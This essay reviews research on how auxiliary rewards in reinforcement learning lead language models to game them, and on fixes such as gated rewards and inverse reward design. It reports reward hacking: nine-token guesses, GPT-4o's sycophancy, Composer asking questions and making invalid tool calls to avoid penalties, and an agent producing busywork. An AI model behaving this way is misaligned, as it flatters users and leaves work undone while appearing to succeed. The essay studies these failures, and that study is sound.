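How much the weight matters therefore depends on how often the model fails every attempt. Before training, Qwen3-4B was right on 4.8 per cent of single attempts at the test problems. If the training problems are about as hard, at least two-thirds of groups of eight attempts contain no right answer. Short answers were also rare, at 1.1 per cent, but standardisation magnifies rare successes. If all eight answers are wrong and only one is short, the short one gets an advantage of 2.65.

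*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation for a different training method. Its auxiliary reward is too small to lift an answer that loses on the main reward above one that wins. But when all answers in a group tie on the main reward, the auxiliary weight approximately cancels, and differences in auxiliary reward produce advantages of ordinary size.

Li and colleagues used their simplified model to calculate the highest safe brevity weight if no answer could be both right and short ($\eta = 0$). They set the weight on correctness to 1, used groups of eight, and started from a policy that mostly aimed for correctness. The highest safe brevity weight was 0.88 at $\rho = 0.7$, 0.52 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.21 at $\rho = 0.3$. At $\rho = 0.2$, brevity took over even at a weight of 0.001. Real training sets mix easy and hard problems, so a weight that is safe for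 some will be too high for others.

The auxiliary reward in the negative-answer task, the counterpart of brevity, was tested at weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Lower weights delayed the failure, but at every weight the model eventually gave nearly 100 per cent negative answers, and its accuracy ended at 0.02 or 0.03, compared with 0.31 for correctness alone. On Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the auxiliary reward worked in this task. Pass@4 was 0.616 and only 4.1 per cent of answers were negative, about the same as with correctness alone. The same weights failed on the same model with the brevity reward, where pass@4 was 0.213, so a weight that works for one auxiliary reward may not work for another.

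These results don't rule out small weights in general. The sweep covered one model and one artificial reward, tested no weight below 0.1, and kept group standardisation. In the simplified model, leaving out the division by $s$ makes the safe limit $\rho$, because training then follows the expected reward. At a weight of 0.1, the four short answers in the all-wrong group would get an advantage of 0.05 instead of 1. Li and colleagues tested a version of GRPO without the division, called Dr.GRPO, but only with equal weights. The incentive already favoured guessing at those weights, so its failure there is unsurprising. They did not test the more promising combination of a small weight and no standardisation.

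That combination might have its own drawbacks. Without rescaling, Metoyer's agents stopped farming the auxiliary rewards, but they also failed to learn DoorKey from the primary reward alone. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Without the division, the model's calls improved as much as they did under ordinary GRPO, but the model never learned the format.

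### Normalised and constrained rewards

Another fix is to standardise each reward separately before adding them. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *MO-GRPO* because ordinary GRPO gives the most influence to whichever reward varies most within a group. They used ordinary GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more, and the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese at all. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability.

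Standardising the rewards separately fixed this. A language model acting as judge chose the new translations over the base model's 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 35.6 per cent for translations from ordinary GRPO. In Li and colleagues' experiments, though, the same method did no better than adding the rewards up. It gave Qwen3-4B a pass@4 of 0.217 with the brevity reward and 0.021 with the negative-answer reward.

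The results are compatible because the two tasks differ. A translation accuracy score can rank several imperfect translations, so it nearly always gives the model something to learn from. A right-or-wrong reward gives nothing when every answer is wrong. Standardising it separately can't create a difference that isn't there, and the brevity reward still supplies advantages of full size. The method corrects for rewards on different scales, but in these maths problems one reward was much easier to earn than the other. (The theorem doesn't cover separate standardisation. In the simplified model with $\rho = 0.9$, it still selects brevity if $\eta$ is below 0.18, but above that the outcome depends on the starting point.)

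Liu and colleagues also standardise each reward separately, then apply the designer's weights so that standardisation doesn't erase them. On maths problems with a length limit, this raised accuracy by up to 6.3 per cent over ordinary GRPO. But they found that a model often pursues a much easier reward, and that even a large difference in weights may not prevent this.

Li and colleagues also trained the model to maximise correctness under the constraint that at least half its answers be short. The training program raised the brevity weight while too few answers were short and lowered it once enough were. After the model passed the target, the weight fell to zero within about 20 steps, and from then on only correctness counted. The model still ended with 9-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.222.

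The model probably couldn't recover because all its answers to a question had become nearly identical. If all eight answers are the same, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Removing a bad auxiliary reward halfway through training may therefore be too late. The constraint was also odd for a designer who cares most about correctness, since it set a minimum for brevity. A minimum for correctness would be a different test, and closer to what Bao and colleagues recommend for requirements that designers should not trade away.

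Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour, a common safeguard, didn't help either. With a light penalty, the model still ended up making short guesses, and with a penalty 100 times stronger, it hardly learned anything.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

The rule that Li and colleagues propose pays nothing for a wrong answer, however short:

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

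The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the brevity bonus. At $\lambda = 1$, which they used in the main experiments, a wrong answer earns 0, a right but long answer earns 0.5 and a right and short answer earns 1. This is called a gate, because correctness has to open the way for the auxiliary reward. (Li and colleagues choose which reward controls the gate with short test runs, and in all their experiments these picked correctness.)

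When all eight answers in a group are wrong, they now all get a reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from them, which is better than learning to guess. In the group with one long right answer, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. A second theorem shows that, in the simplified model, GRPO with the gate pushes toward correctness from any starting point, for any $\lambda > 0$, as long as $\rho > 0$ and $\eta < 1$.

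Rewarding only answers that were both right and short failed in the experiments, where Qwen3-4B ended at 0.219 with 9-token answers. Long correct solutions received no reward, so the model had no incentive to learn to solve problems first and shorten the solutions later. Giving partial reward to long correct answers seems to be as important as giving none to short wrong ones.

The gate worked much better:

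| Setting for Qwen3-4B | Correctness alone | Gate | Change in the auxiliary quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.634 | 0.581 | 310 tokens down to 175 |
| Negative answers | 0.634 | 0.632 | 3.9% negative, then 4.1% |
| Programs under 60 ms | 0.593 | 0.595 | 486 ms down to 434 ms |

With the brevity reward, answers were 44 per cent shorter than with correctness alone, and pass@4 was about five percentage points lower. On Qwen3-1.7B, they were 33 per cent shorter and pass@4 fell from 0.481 to 0.453. The result was also fairly insensitive to $\lambda$. When Li and colleagues varied it from 0.25 to 4 on the smaller model, single-attempt accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282, against 0.310 for correctness alone. A designer's prior about the size of the bonus can therefore be quite wrong without causing the model to fail the task.

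Some of the brevity still spread to answers that earned no reward for it. Under the gate, 70.5 per cent of Qwen3-4B's answers were short, but only 33.2 per cent were both short and right. So about 37 per cent were short and wrong, compared with 8 per cent after training on correctness alone. The model writes each answer before it is graded, so a habit of brevity learned from correct answers can carry over to harder problems that need more work.

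The idea didn't begin with this work. Liu and colleagues had already recommended that an easy reward should count only when a harder one passes a threshold, and they credit earlier researchers with it. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images and text, multiplies its reward for good intermediate steps by the correctness of the final answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports that a gate fixed a search agent with four auxiliary terms. Its reward is

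$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\text{sigmoid}(F_1)\,(\text{grounding} + \text{cost} + \text{redundancy} + \text{action penalty})$$

where $F_1$ measures, from 0 to 1, how well the answer matches the correct one. The sigmoid function rises smoothly and equals 0.73 when its input is 1. Some of these terms can be negative, and that needs care. A completely wrong answer scores 0 whatever it cost. A perfect answer scores $1 + 0.73$ times the auxiliary total, so if the penalties add up to more than about 1.37, it is worse to be right than wrong. With a gate on penalties, the designer still has to limit their size.

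A gate also delays the auxiliary reward's influence. *CONCUR* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with gated rewards on maths, code and instruction following, and found that early in training each gated reward mostly repeated its primary reward. This is to be expected while answers differ almost entirely in whether they are right. Brevity can matter only once a group contains several right answers of different lengths.

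### How far the result extends

The auxiliary rewards in these experiments were designed to be easy to earn. A real designer might reward brevity, but perhaps on a gradual scale and with a more generous limit. Only 20 per cent of answers from the correctness-trained Qwen3-4B were under 200 tokens, so meeting the target required a large change.

The failure was less consistent when the model had more room to write. Li and colleagues trained the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B with a 512-token target and a 4,096-token limit. Under the summed reward, typical answers shrank to 9 tokens early on, but the model then recovered and kept oscillating. Its final accuracy was 0.579, compared with 0.708 for correctness alone and 0.663 for the gate. The failure under the negative-answer reward was harder to detect early, because accuracy stayed near the reference for most of training before collapsing to 0.044.

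The gate worked less well on the two Llama models, where every rule that shortened answers also lowered accuracy. Rewarding correctness alone gave an accuracy of 0.766 on both models, while the gate gave 0.657 on the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.627 on the 8-billion-parameter one. The constrained rule, which had failed on Qwen, also stayed above 0.6 on both.

The theory is also limited because it models a single decision between three fixed behaviours, which leaves out the gradual learning by which a model might find short solutions. Convergence can also be extremely slow. In one calculation with $\rho = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.8$, brevity took about a million updates to take over, longer than any training run would last. The gate also requires a single primary objective. If a designer wants a model to be both helpful and safe, gating safety on helpfulness would give no reward for safely refusing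 a dangerous request, and gating helpfulness on safety requires a safety score reliable enough to determine whether helpfulness is rewarded at all.

More ordinary objectives do interfere with each other, though usually less dramatically. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* trained three small models on maths with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, combined in ten ways. In 19 of the 30 runs, one objective fell well below its peak while another improved, and accuracy was always the one that fell. But 18 of those runs used the two models from the older Qwen2.5 family. On the third model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the fixed weighted sum caused interference.

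Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base reached a final accuracy of 0.535 when rewarded for accuracy alone and 0.359 when rewarded for a fixed sum of all three objectives. Programs written by a related model shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and covered much less of the original. These runs used REINFORCE++. Repeating the maths runs with GRPO produced interference in 21 of 30, so the problem occurred with both algorithms.

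The explanation there is a covariance law. A small training step improves an objective if, among the model's current answers, those that do better on that objective also tend to have a higher combined score. When every answer to a question is wrong, accuracy has no covariance with the combined score, so the step does not directly improve it. But the law describes only one step at a time, and it failed to predict some of the worst declines. Accuracy on the maths problems fell from 0.50 to 0.36 under the fixed sum even though almost no questions had a negative covariance.

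The same work used the law in a method called COVER, which adjusts weights during training by raising an objective's weight when the covariance falls below a target. At the highest target tested, the weight on accuracy reached 74 per cent of the total, and accuracy ended at 0.435 instead of 0.358. This was an improvement, but still well below the 0.535 from training on accuracy alone. COVER did not prevent the collapse of the summaries, probably because they collapsed faster than it could shift the weights.

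Lu and colleagues, whose simpler method multiplied the whole reward, also tried a method that changes the individual weights. It computes the gradient of each objective, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to improve that objective. It then raises the weight of an objective whose gradient is large and points the same way as the other gradients. On Qwen3-8B, the weight on conciseness fell quickly from a third to about 0.2, while the weight on accuracy kept growing. With GRPO, average accuracy was 0.836 at 650 tokens, compared with 0.830 at 861 tokens for fixed equal weights.

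Even the fixed weights caused no collapse there. Qwen3-8B already solved most of the problems, so groups with no right answer were presumably uncommon. The gradient method might make matters worse on problems that a model can't yet solve. If every answer in a group is wrong, accuracy contributes no gradient but conciseness still does, so by the formula the weight should move towards conciseness. Lu and colleagues didn't test this case, but they report that shortening answers consistently lowered accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, and that changing the weights helped little.

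## Has this happened outside controlled experiments?

Li and colleagues could attribute their models' guessing to the brevity reward because they also trained the same models without it. None of the developers below published such a comparison. The evidence comes from the developers' own accounts of what went wrong, some much better supported than others.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT chatbot, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The sycophantic new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

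OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the flattery to the company's focusing too much on short-term feedback. Its follow-up on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives a more detailed but less certain explanation.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behavior), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This is the only new reward OpenAI names, though the update also changed memory and included fresher data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It doesn't say what that primary signal measured or how it weighted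 the signals.

Each change had looked beneficial individually, but changes like that can still do harm together. In a made-up example, the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.4 points above a flattering one, and two separate changes each move the comparison 0.3 points towards flattery. A team that tested the changes one at a time would approve both, because the candid reply still leads by 0.1 with either change alone, but with both changes the flattering reply leads by 0.2.

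The assumption about correlation was probably the one that failed. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which sounds right, but a thumbs-up can mean that the answer was good or only that it was agreeable. The weight may also have been wrong, but nobody outside the company can check.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users, those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response despite the testers' concerns, and later called that the wrong decision.

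The A/B tests were a poor check on this reward because OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the metrics it uses in them, so the auxiliary reward was in effect part of the task metric. A model trained on thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved.

OpenAI knows first-hand what it changed, what the tests showed and when it withdrew the update, but it is less certain about the cause. It calls its explanation an "early assessment", says that each change "may have played a part" and thinks that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The rollback removed all the changes at once, so it doesn't help narrow down the cause.

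### Goblins

A year later OpenAI traced a much less serious problem to a reward, and this time it published figures. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" rose by 52 per cent. The increase was even bigger after GPT-5.4, and the mentions clustered among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

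The Nerdy personality's instructions to be playful explain some of this. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same training task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets, it tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs without them.

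OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. A model can also later be trained to imitate outputs from earlier training. OpenAI searched the examples for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it picked up the habit even though it never had a Nerdy setting.

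The audit is good evidence that the reward pushed the model towards mentioning goblins. A scorer meant to recognise playfulness gave extra points for one easily produced sign of it. But OpenAI doesn't say how many extra points, and doesn't report retraining the same model without the reward. Goblin mentions fell after OpenAI retired the personality, but this also removed the playful instructions, so the fall is weak evidence of the reward's effect. The models over-collected by using far more creature metaphors than anyone wanted. It is hard to call this a purpose violation unless the metaphors made the answers worse, and OpenAI reports no loss of accuracy.

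### Questions instead of edits

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company turns users' responses to the current version into rewards and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits to users' code. Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Editing rates would have fallen steeply if the team hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

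Cursor hasn't published the formula, but a simple version shows the problem. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1 and a question scores 0. If an edit has a probability $p$ of being good, it scores $2p - 1$ on average, so asking is better whenever $p$ is below one half. Asking makes sense if the answer raises $p$. But on a hard task where $p$ stays at 0.4 whatever the user says, the best policy is to keep asking and never edit. Subtracting 0.5 for a request that ends without an edit would lower the threshold to 0.25, so the agent would attempt the task.

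This case fits the pattern only loosely, because Composer was avoiding a penalty rather than collecting a bonus, and Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the edit-based part of the reward was primary or auxiliary. Still, one component of a combined reward let Composer score higher by leaving the work undone. The team responded by changing the reward, which tests the explanation more directly than OpenAI's rollback did, although they describe no parallel run with the old reward.

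Another loophole in Composer's training came from a data filter, so no choice of reward weights would have fixed it. The team originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later version with a whole set of auxiliary rewards. They cover coding style and communication, with penalties for faults such as leaving to-do items unfinished. There is also a length penalty:

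$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ is a weighted count of tokens, tool calls and turns. Each extra unit of $x$ adds a penalty of $(1+kx)^{-q}$, where $k$ and $q$ control how quickly the penalty per unit falls. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the penalty is about 1 for the first unit and about 0.1 for the hundredth, so the pressure to be brief is strong on easy tasks and weak on long ones.

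Cursor's developers saw the model start writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal, and they sometimes added new rewards to correct such habits. The length penalty might explain the comments, since a model could move its reasoning to wherever it is penalized least. But Cursor doesn't say this or publish the penalties, so neither habit counts as a documented case.

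The Composer 2 work supports one part of the explanation for the nine-token answers. Cursor left out group standardisation because it greatly magnifies small differences between equally correct attempts. Composer 2 started from a model with about a trillion parameters, so this concern isn't confined to small research models.

### Activity without repairs

The clearest description of a model that appears active without completing its task comes from a practitioner working with one or a few GPUs, not from a commercial product. Verma's (2026) book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, which also describes the gated search agent, recounts six attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter model to repair software. The training set had about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from GitHub. The model typed commands in a sealed container with a copy of the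 project, and the project's own tests determined whether it had fixed the bug.

In the first run, the reward was 1 if the tests passed and 0 otherwise. The model rarely fixed a bug, so in nearly every group all the attempts scored 0 and GRPO had no reward differences to learn from. *SWE-TRACE*, which trains models for the same kind of work, reports the same weakness in pass-or-fail rewards. Within about 30 steps, the outputs of Verma's model had shrunk to about four tokens and almost stopped varying.

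The second and third runs added safeguards that prevented this collapse, but the model's reward declined. In the fourth run, Verma added partial credit for steps that usually go with a repair, such as editing a file, running the tests and producing a diff (a record of the code changes). Failed attempts now earned different amounts, which gave GRPO something to learn from, and the run produced the first stable reward signal. The fifth run collapsed again. The sixth, with a new learning-rate schedule and stronger safeguards, stayed stable until Verma stopped it at step 146.

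The model was still not learning to fix bugs. Only about 5 per cent of attempts passed any test, and the highest rewards came from the same tasks as before. Verma concludes that the partial credit solved the problem of identical scores but rewarded activity instead of bug fixes, so the model made more useless edits, test runs and diffs.

The figures support part of this. The average reward at the end was about 0.181, and the highest was about 0.37. Even if every attempt that passed a test had earned 0.37, those attempts would have contributed only $0.05 \times 0.37 \approx 0.02$ to the average. About nine-tenths of the reward therefore went to attempts that passed no test.

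But the average had been about 0.196 at step 16, so it fell slightly over the next 130 steps. If the model had been getting better at collecting partial credit, the average should have risen. Perhaps the model learned most of the busywork in the first 16 steps, or did more of one activity and less of another. Verma gives no breakdown that would show which.

It is also doubtful that the model could have done better. Verma ranks the scarcity of successes as the most serious cause, and ranks the model's limited ability and the misdirected partial credit equally below it. If a model of this size could hardly ever repair these projects, the busywork prevented few successes. Training the final setup again without partial credit would have helped to separate these causes. The existing runs can't separate them, because the fourth also changed how the training averaged its loss, and the sixth changed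 several settings at once.

*CodeLift* (2026) also finds problems with giving partial credit for passing some of the tests. Most of a project's tests usually check that existing features still work, and those pass before the model has done anything. Suppose 98 tests check existing features and 2 check the repair. A model that changes nothing scores 0.98, while one that fixes the bug but causes three of the other tests to fail scores 0.97. The paper also warns that a patch can score well on easy tests while failing every hard one.

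### Were the weights to blame?

To attribute a failure to a reward's weight, one has to show that the same reward with a smaller weight would have avoided it. Nobody reports trying this in any of these cases.

The GPT-4o update fits the description best, because OpenAI thinks the primary signal lost influence. But the evidence for that is a hedged assessment that OpenAI made within days of the rollback, and the update changed several things. An over-weighted feedback reward is therefore a plausible cause, but it is far from established.

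The evidence that a reward was responsible is much stronger for the goblins, but it points to a faulty scorer. A smaller weight might have slowed the habit's spread, but the scorer would still have scored goblins higher.

In the simple version of Composer's reward, the weight makes no difference. Halving the points for good and bad edits leaves the threshold at one half, because asking a question still earns 0. The reward lacked a penalty for not doing the work.

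The software-repair runs are the weakest evidence. Verma's partial credit was a poor guide to repair, but the agent also failed to learn to fix bugs in the first run, which had no partial credit.

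## Can an agent work out how far to trust the reward it was given?

Every agent described so far maximised its reward as written, including any mistake in the weights. An agent could instead treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and estimate how far to trust it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) formalises this idea using Bayesian inference. Its agent has a prior in the strict sense, a probability distribution over possible true rewards, and updates it after seeing the reward the designer wrote.

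In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has only grass and dirt in mind, so her reward doesn't cover lava. On maps without lava, a reward that penalised lava would produce the same behaviour as hers. The robot should therefore conclude that Alice's reward is evidence of her preferences about grass but not about lava.

### From a written reward to a probable one

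Let $\phi$ be a list of the features of a run, such as the number of steps on grass, and let the reward be a weighted sum of them, $w \cdot \phi$. The designer wrote the weights $\tilde w$, and the true weights $w$ are unknown. An agent that optimises $\tilde w$ in the training environment gathers certain features on average, which we can call $\tilde\phi$. The chance that a designer with true weights $w$ would write $\tilde w$ is then

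$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}$$

The product $w \cdot \tilde\phi$ measures how good the resulting behaviour is by the true reward. So designers are more likely to write rewards that work well in training, and $\beta$ sets how reliably they do so. $Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward that the designer could have written. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate after seeing the written reward (the posterior) is

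$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

where $P(w)$ is the prior. Without $Z(w)$, a candidate that gave every run a high reward would win automatically. Dividing by it means that a candidate gains only if the written reward does better by that candidate's standard than the alternatives would have done.

Computing $Z(w)$ takes a lot of computation because each alternative reward requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore either sample a few alternatives or use a shortcut from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour. With the shortcut, the agent acts as if the designer had given it $\beta$ demonstrations with features $\tilde\phi$.

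The agent still has to act on the posterior. Maximising the average reward would be the same as using the average weights, which ignores how uncertain they are. The agent instead draws a set $W$ of weights from the posterior and picks the run $\xi$ with the best worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w \in W}\ w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

In a preliminary comparison, taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole run. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the whole-run version needs a single sample in which every kind of terrain has a low reward.

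### Lavaland

They tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. In a second version, it had two sensors whose readings always matched in training. In the test, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a racing game in which earning points coincides with winning until the agent finds a loophole. A robot that took the reward literally could head for the lava, while the cautious one went to a target that registered as such on both sensors.

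Two harder versions had no lava feature. The robot saw 50 numbers for each cell, and the designer valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. In one version, the designer fitted a reward directly to the numbers, using 1,000 sampled examples of the safe terrains. In the other, the designer trained a classifier to identify the terrain and based the reward on its output.

The robot entered lava less often with inverse reward design than when it took the reward literally, though the paper reports the rates only in a bar chart. The classifier version was much harder for every method, because the classifier could label lava as the target before the robot reasoned about rewards. These results are encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers simulated the designer, and lava never appeared in training, so the robot only had to avoid something new.

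### Two beliefs about the items

Over-collection is a less favourable case because the agent has seen the auxiliary reward before. Suppose a designer writes a reward of 10 for reaching a goal and 2 for each item. The agent assigns probability $p$ to the hypothesis that items really are worth 2, and $1-p$ to the hypothesis that they are worth nothing and the designer rewarded them only as a guide. In training, five items lie on the route to the goal, so an agent trained on either reward behaves the same way.

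Since $\tilde\phi$ is the same for both rewards, the designer has a one-half chance of writing either one under each hypothesis. The likelihoods cancel, so the posterior equals the prior. More training on the same route would not change this.

Now suppose that after deployment an item reappears every 5 steps, and there are no items on the way to the goal. The agent has 200 steps, and reaching the goal takes 50 of them.

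| Policy | Items | Total if items are worth 2 | Total if items are worth 0 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Collect for 150 steps, then finish | 30 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Collect for all 200 steps | 40 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the average acts as if each item were worth $2p$. Collecting to the end averages $80p$ and finishing at the last moment averages $10 + 60p$, so the agent abandons the goal when $p$ is above one half and finishes at the last moment when $p$ is below it. Its behaviour depends entirely on $p$, and the training runs could not provide evidence about that value.

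An agent that plans for the worst case never abandons the goal. It is indifferent between finishing at once and finishing late, but if the true reward included a penalty of 0.01 per step, finishing at once would be better. If items are in fact worth 2, the agent's caution means it forgoes 70 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava.

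How a cautious agent behaves also depends on what it compares its reward with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that worst-case planning needs a reference point, and in Lavaland the average features from training worked best. In the example, the agent would compare every plan with a run that collects five items and finishes. Given the small penalty per step, its best plan is to collect exactly five items and go to the goal, which seems a sensible compromise. But if the reference point were a run that collects items to the end, any other plan would risk losing reward relative to it, and the cautious agent would circle forever.

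None of this helps if the prior leaves out the true reward. Suppose the agent considers only item values of 1.5 and 2. In the worst case, finishing late is now worth 55 and collecting to the end is worth 60, so even the cautious agent neglects the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method shouldn't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reward close to the true one. A designer who never imagined that items might be worthless probably didn't include that possibility.

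The training environment can supply evidence if the written reward is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose the five items had been off the route, so that collecting them lowered the score by 1 point through a slower finish. If items were worthless, the written reward would have produced behaviour worth 9, compared with 10 for a reward that left them out. With $\beta = 1$, a designer would write the item reward only 27 per cent of the time. If items were worth 2, the written reward would have produced behaviour worth 19, and the designer would almost certainly have written it. Starting from even odds, the agent would now put the probability that items matter at 79 per cent. With a more reliable designer, at $\beta = 3$, it would be 95 per cent.

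That inference is reliable only if the reward worked in training. In CoastRunners, the targets reappeared in the training game. An agent that maximised the score there would circle, so $\tilde\phi$ would describe circling, and the formula would favour true rewards under which circling is good. The larger $\beta$ is, the more probability the method would assign to OpenAI having wanted the boat to circle. A designer could avoid this by giving the method the environment they had in mind, in which each target appears once. But they would have to specify that environment, and anyone who noticed that it differed from the training game could fix the reward instead.

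### When the model of the designer is wrong

An agent using inverse reward design relies on a model of the person who wrote the reward, rather than on the reward itself. The model allows for one kind of error, in which designers sometimes pick a worse reward, though less often than a better one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they left systematic mistakes for later work. Those mistakes matter because experts often write rewards as rough signals of which states are good, as the Hungry Thirsty experiment showed. If many designers make the same mistake, the agent can treat it as a preference.

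Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which wrong assumptions about people do the most damage. They studied robots that learn a reward from demonstrations, so their results apply to written rewards only by analogy. They distinguish a literal person, who simply does the task well, from a pedagogic person, who chooses actions that also teach the robot what the task is.

Suppose a robot assigns a probability of one half to being allowed to walk on the grass, then sees someone take the pavement. A literal person who is allowed on the grass would use either surface half the time, so if the robot assumes the person is literal, the probability that grass is allowed falls to one third. A pedagogic person who is allowed on the grass would always walk on it to show that it is allowed, so a robot that assumes the person is teaching concludes that grass is forbidden. If the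 person was literal, grass may still be allowed even though the robot is certain it is not.

Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry is general when the person and the robot share the same payoff. Call a robot literal if it assumes that people are literal. The four possible pairings then rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

1. a pedagogic person and a robot that assumes teaching
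2. a pedagogic person and a literal robot
3. a literal person and a literal robot
4. a literal person and a robot that assumes teaching

The proof compares the pairings of person and robot in turn. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a robot that assumes the person is teaching as with a literal robot, because the first robot is the best possible partner for them. A pedagogic person also adapts to the literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as a literal person would. A literal person does at least as well with the literal robot as with the robot that assumes teaching, because the literal robot is the best possible partner for them. Mistaking a literal person for a teacher is therefore never better than mistaking a teacher for a literal person.

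They then tested the robots on existing data from 60 people who had moved through small grids. The goal was worth 10 points, and each of three tile colours was either safe or cost 2 points, so the robot had to choose between eight possible rewards. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned whatever a learner later scored after watching them. As the theorem predicts, the robot that assumed teaching did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot when people were trying to teach, but that difference was not significant.

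The model of teaching had fitted the data well, so poor prediction is not the obvious explanation. Milli and Dragan found evidence that people vary in how much they teach, which reduces the more elaborate robot's performance more. Letting the robot estimate how much each person teaches made no difference. They also showed that a model can predict people's actions better and still lead the robot to worse conclusions about what those people want.

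Inverse reward design assumes that the designer chose a reward for the behaviour it would produce, so it resembles the robot that assumes the person is teaching. A designer who writes down exactly what an item is worth is closer to the literal person. With that designer, the cautious agent in the example loses 70 points because it reads too much into a correct reward. The theorem doesn't show how common such designers are, but it is a reason not to assume that a more sophisticated reading is safer.

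Asking the designer would often be simpler. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to be an important use of the posterior. In the example, the designer could tell the agent in one answer whether items matter in themselves, which the agent could not learn from any amount of training on the original route.

### Learning the weight from the primary reward

The agent doesn't need a theory of the designer if it can check the auxiliary reward against something more reliable. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, use the primary reward for this. Their method, BARFI, trains an agent on a blend

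$$\tilde R = c + uR_P + wR_A$$

and learns $c$, $u$ and $w$, which can vary from state to state. It has two levels:

$$\max_{c,u,w,\gamma}\ J(\theta) - \lambda\gamma \qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta = \text{Alg}(\tilde R,\gamma)$$

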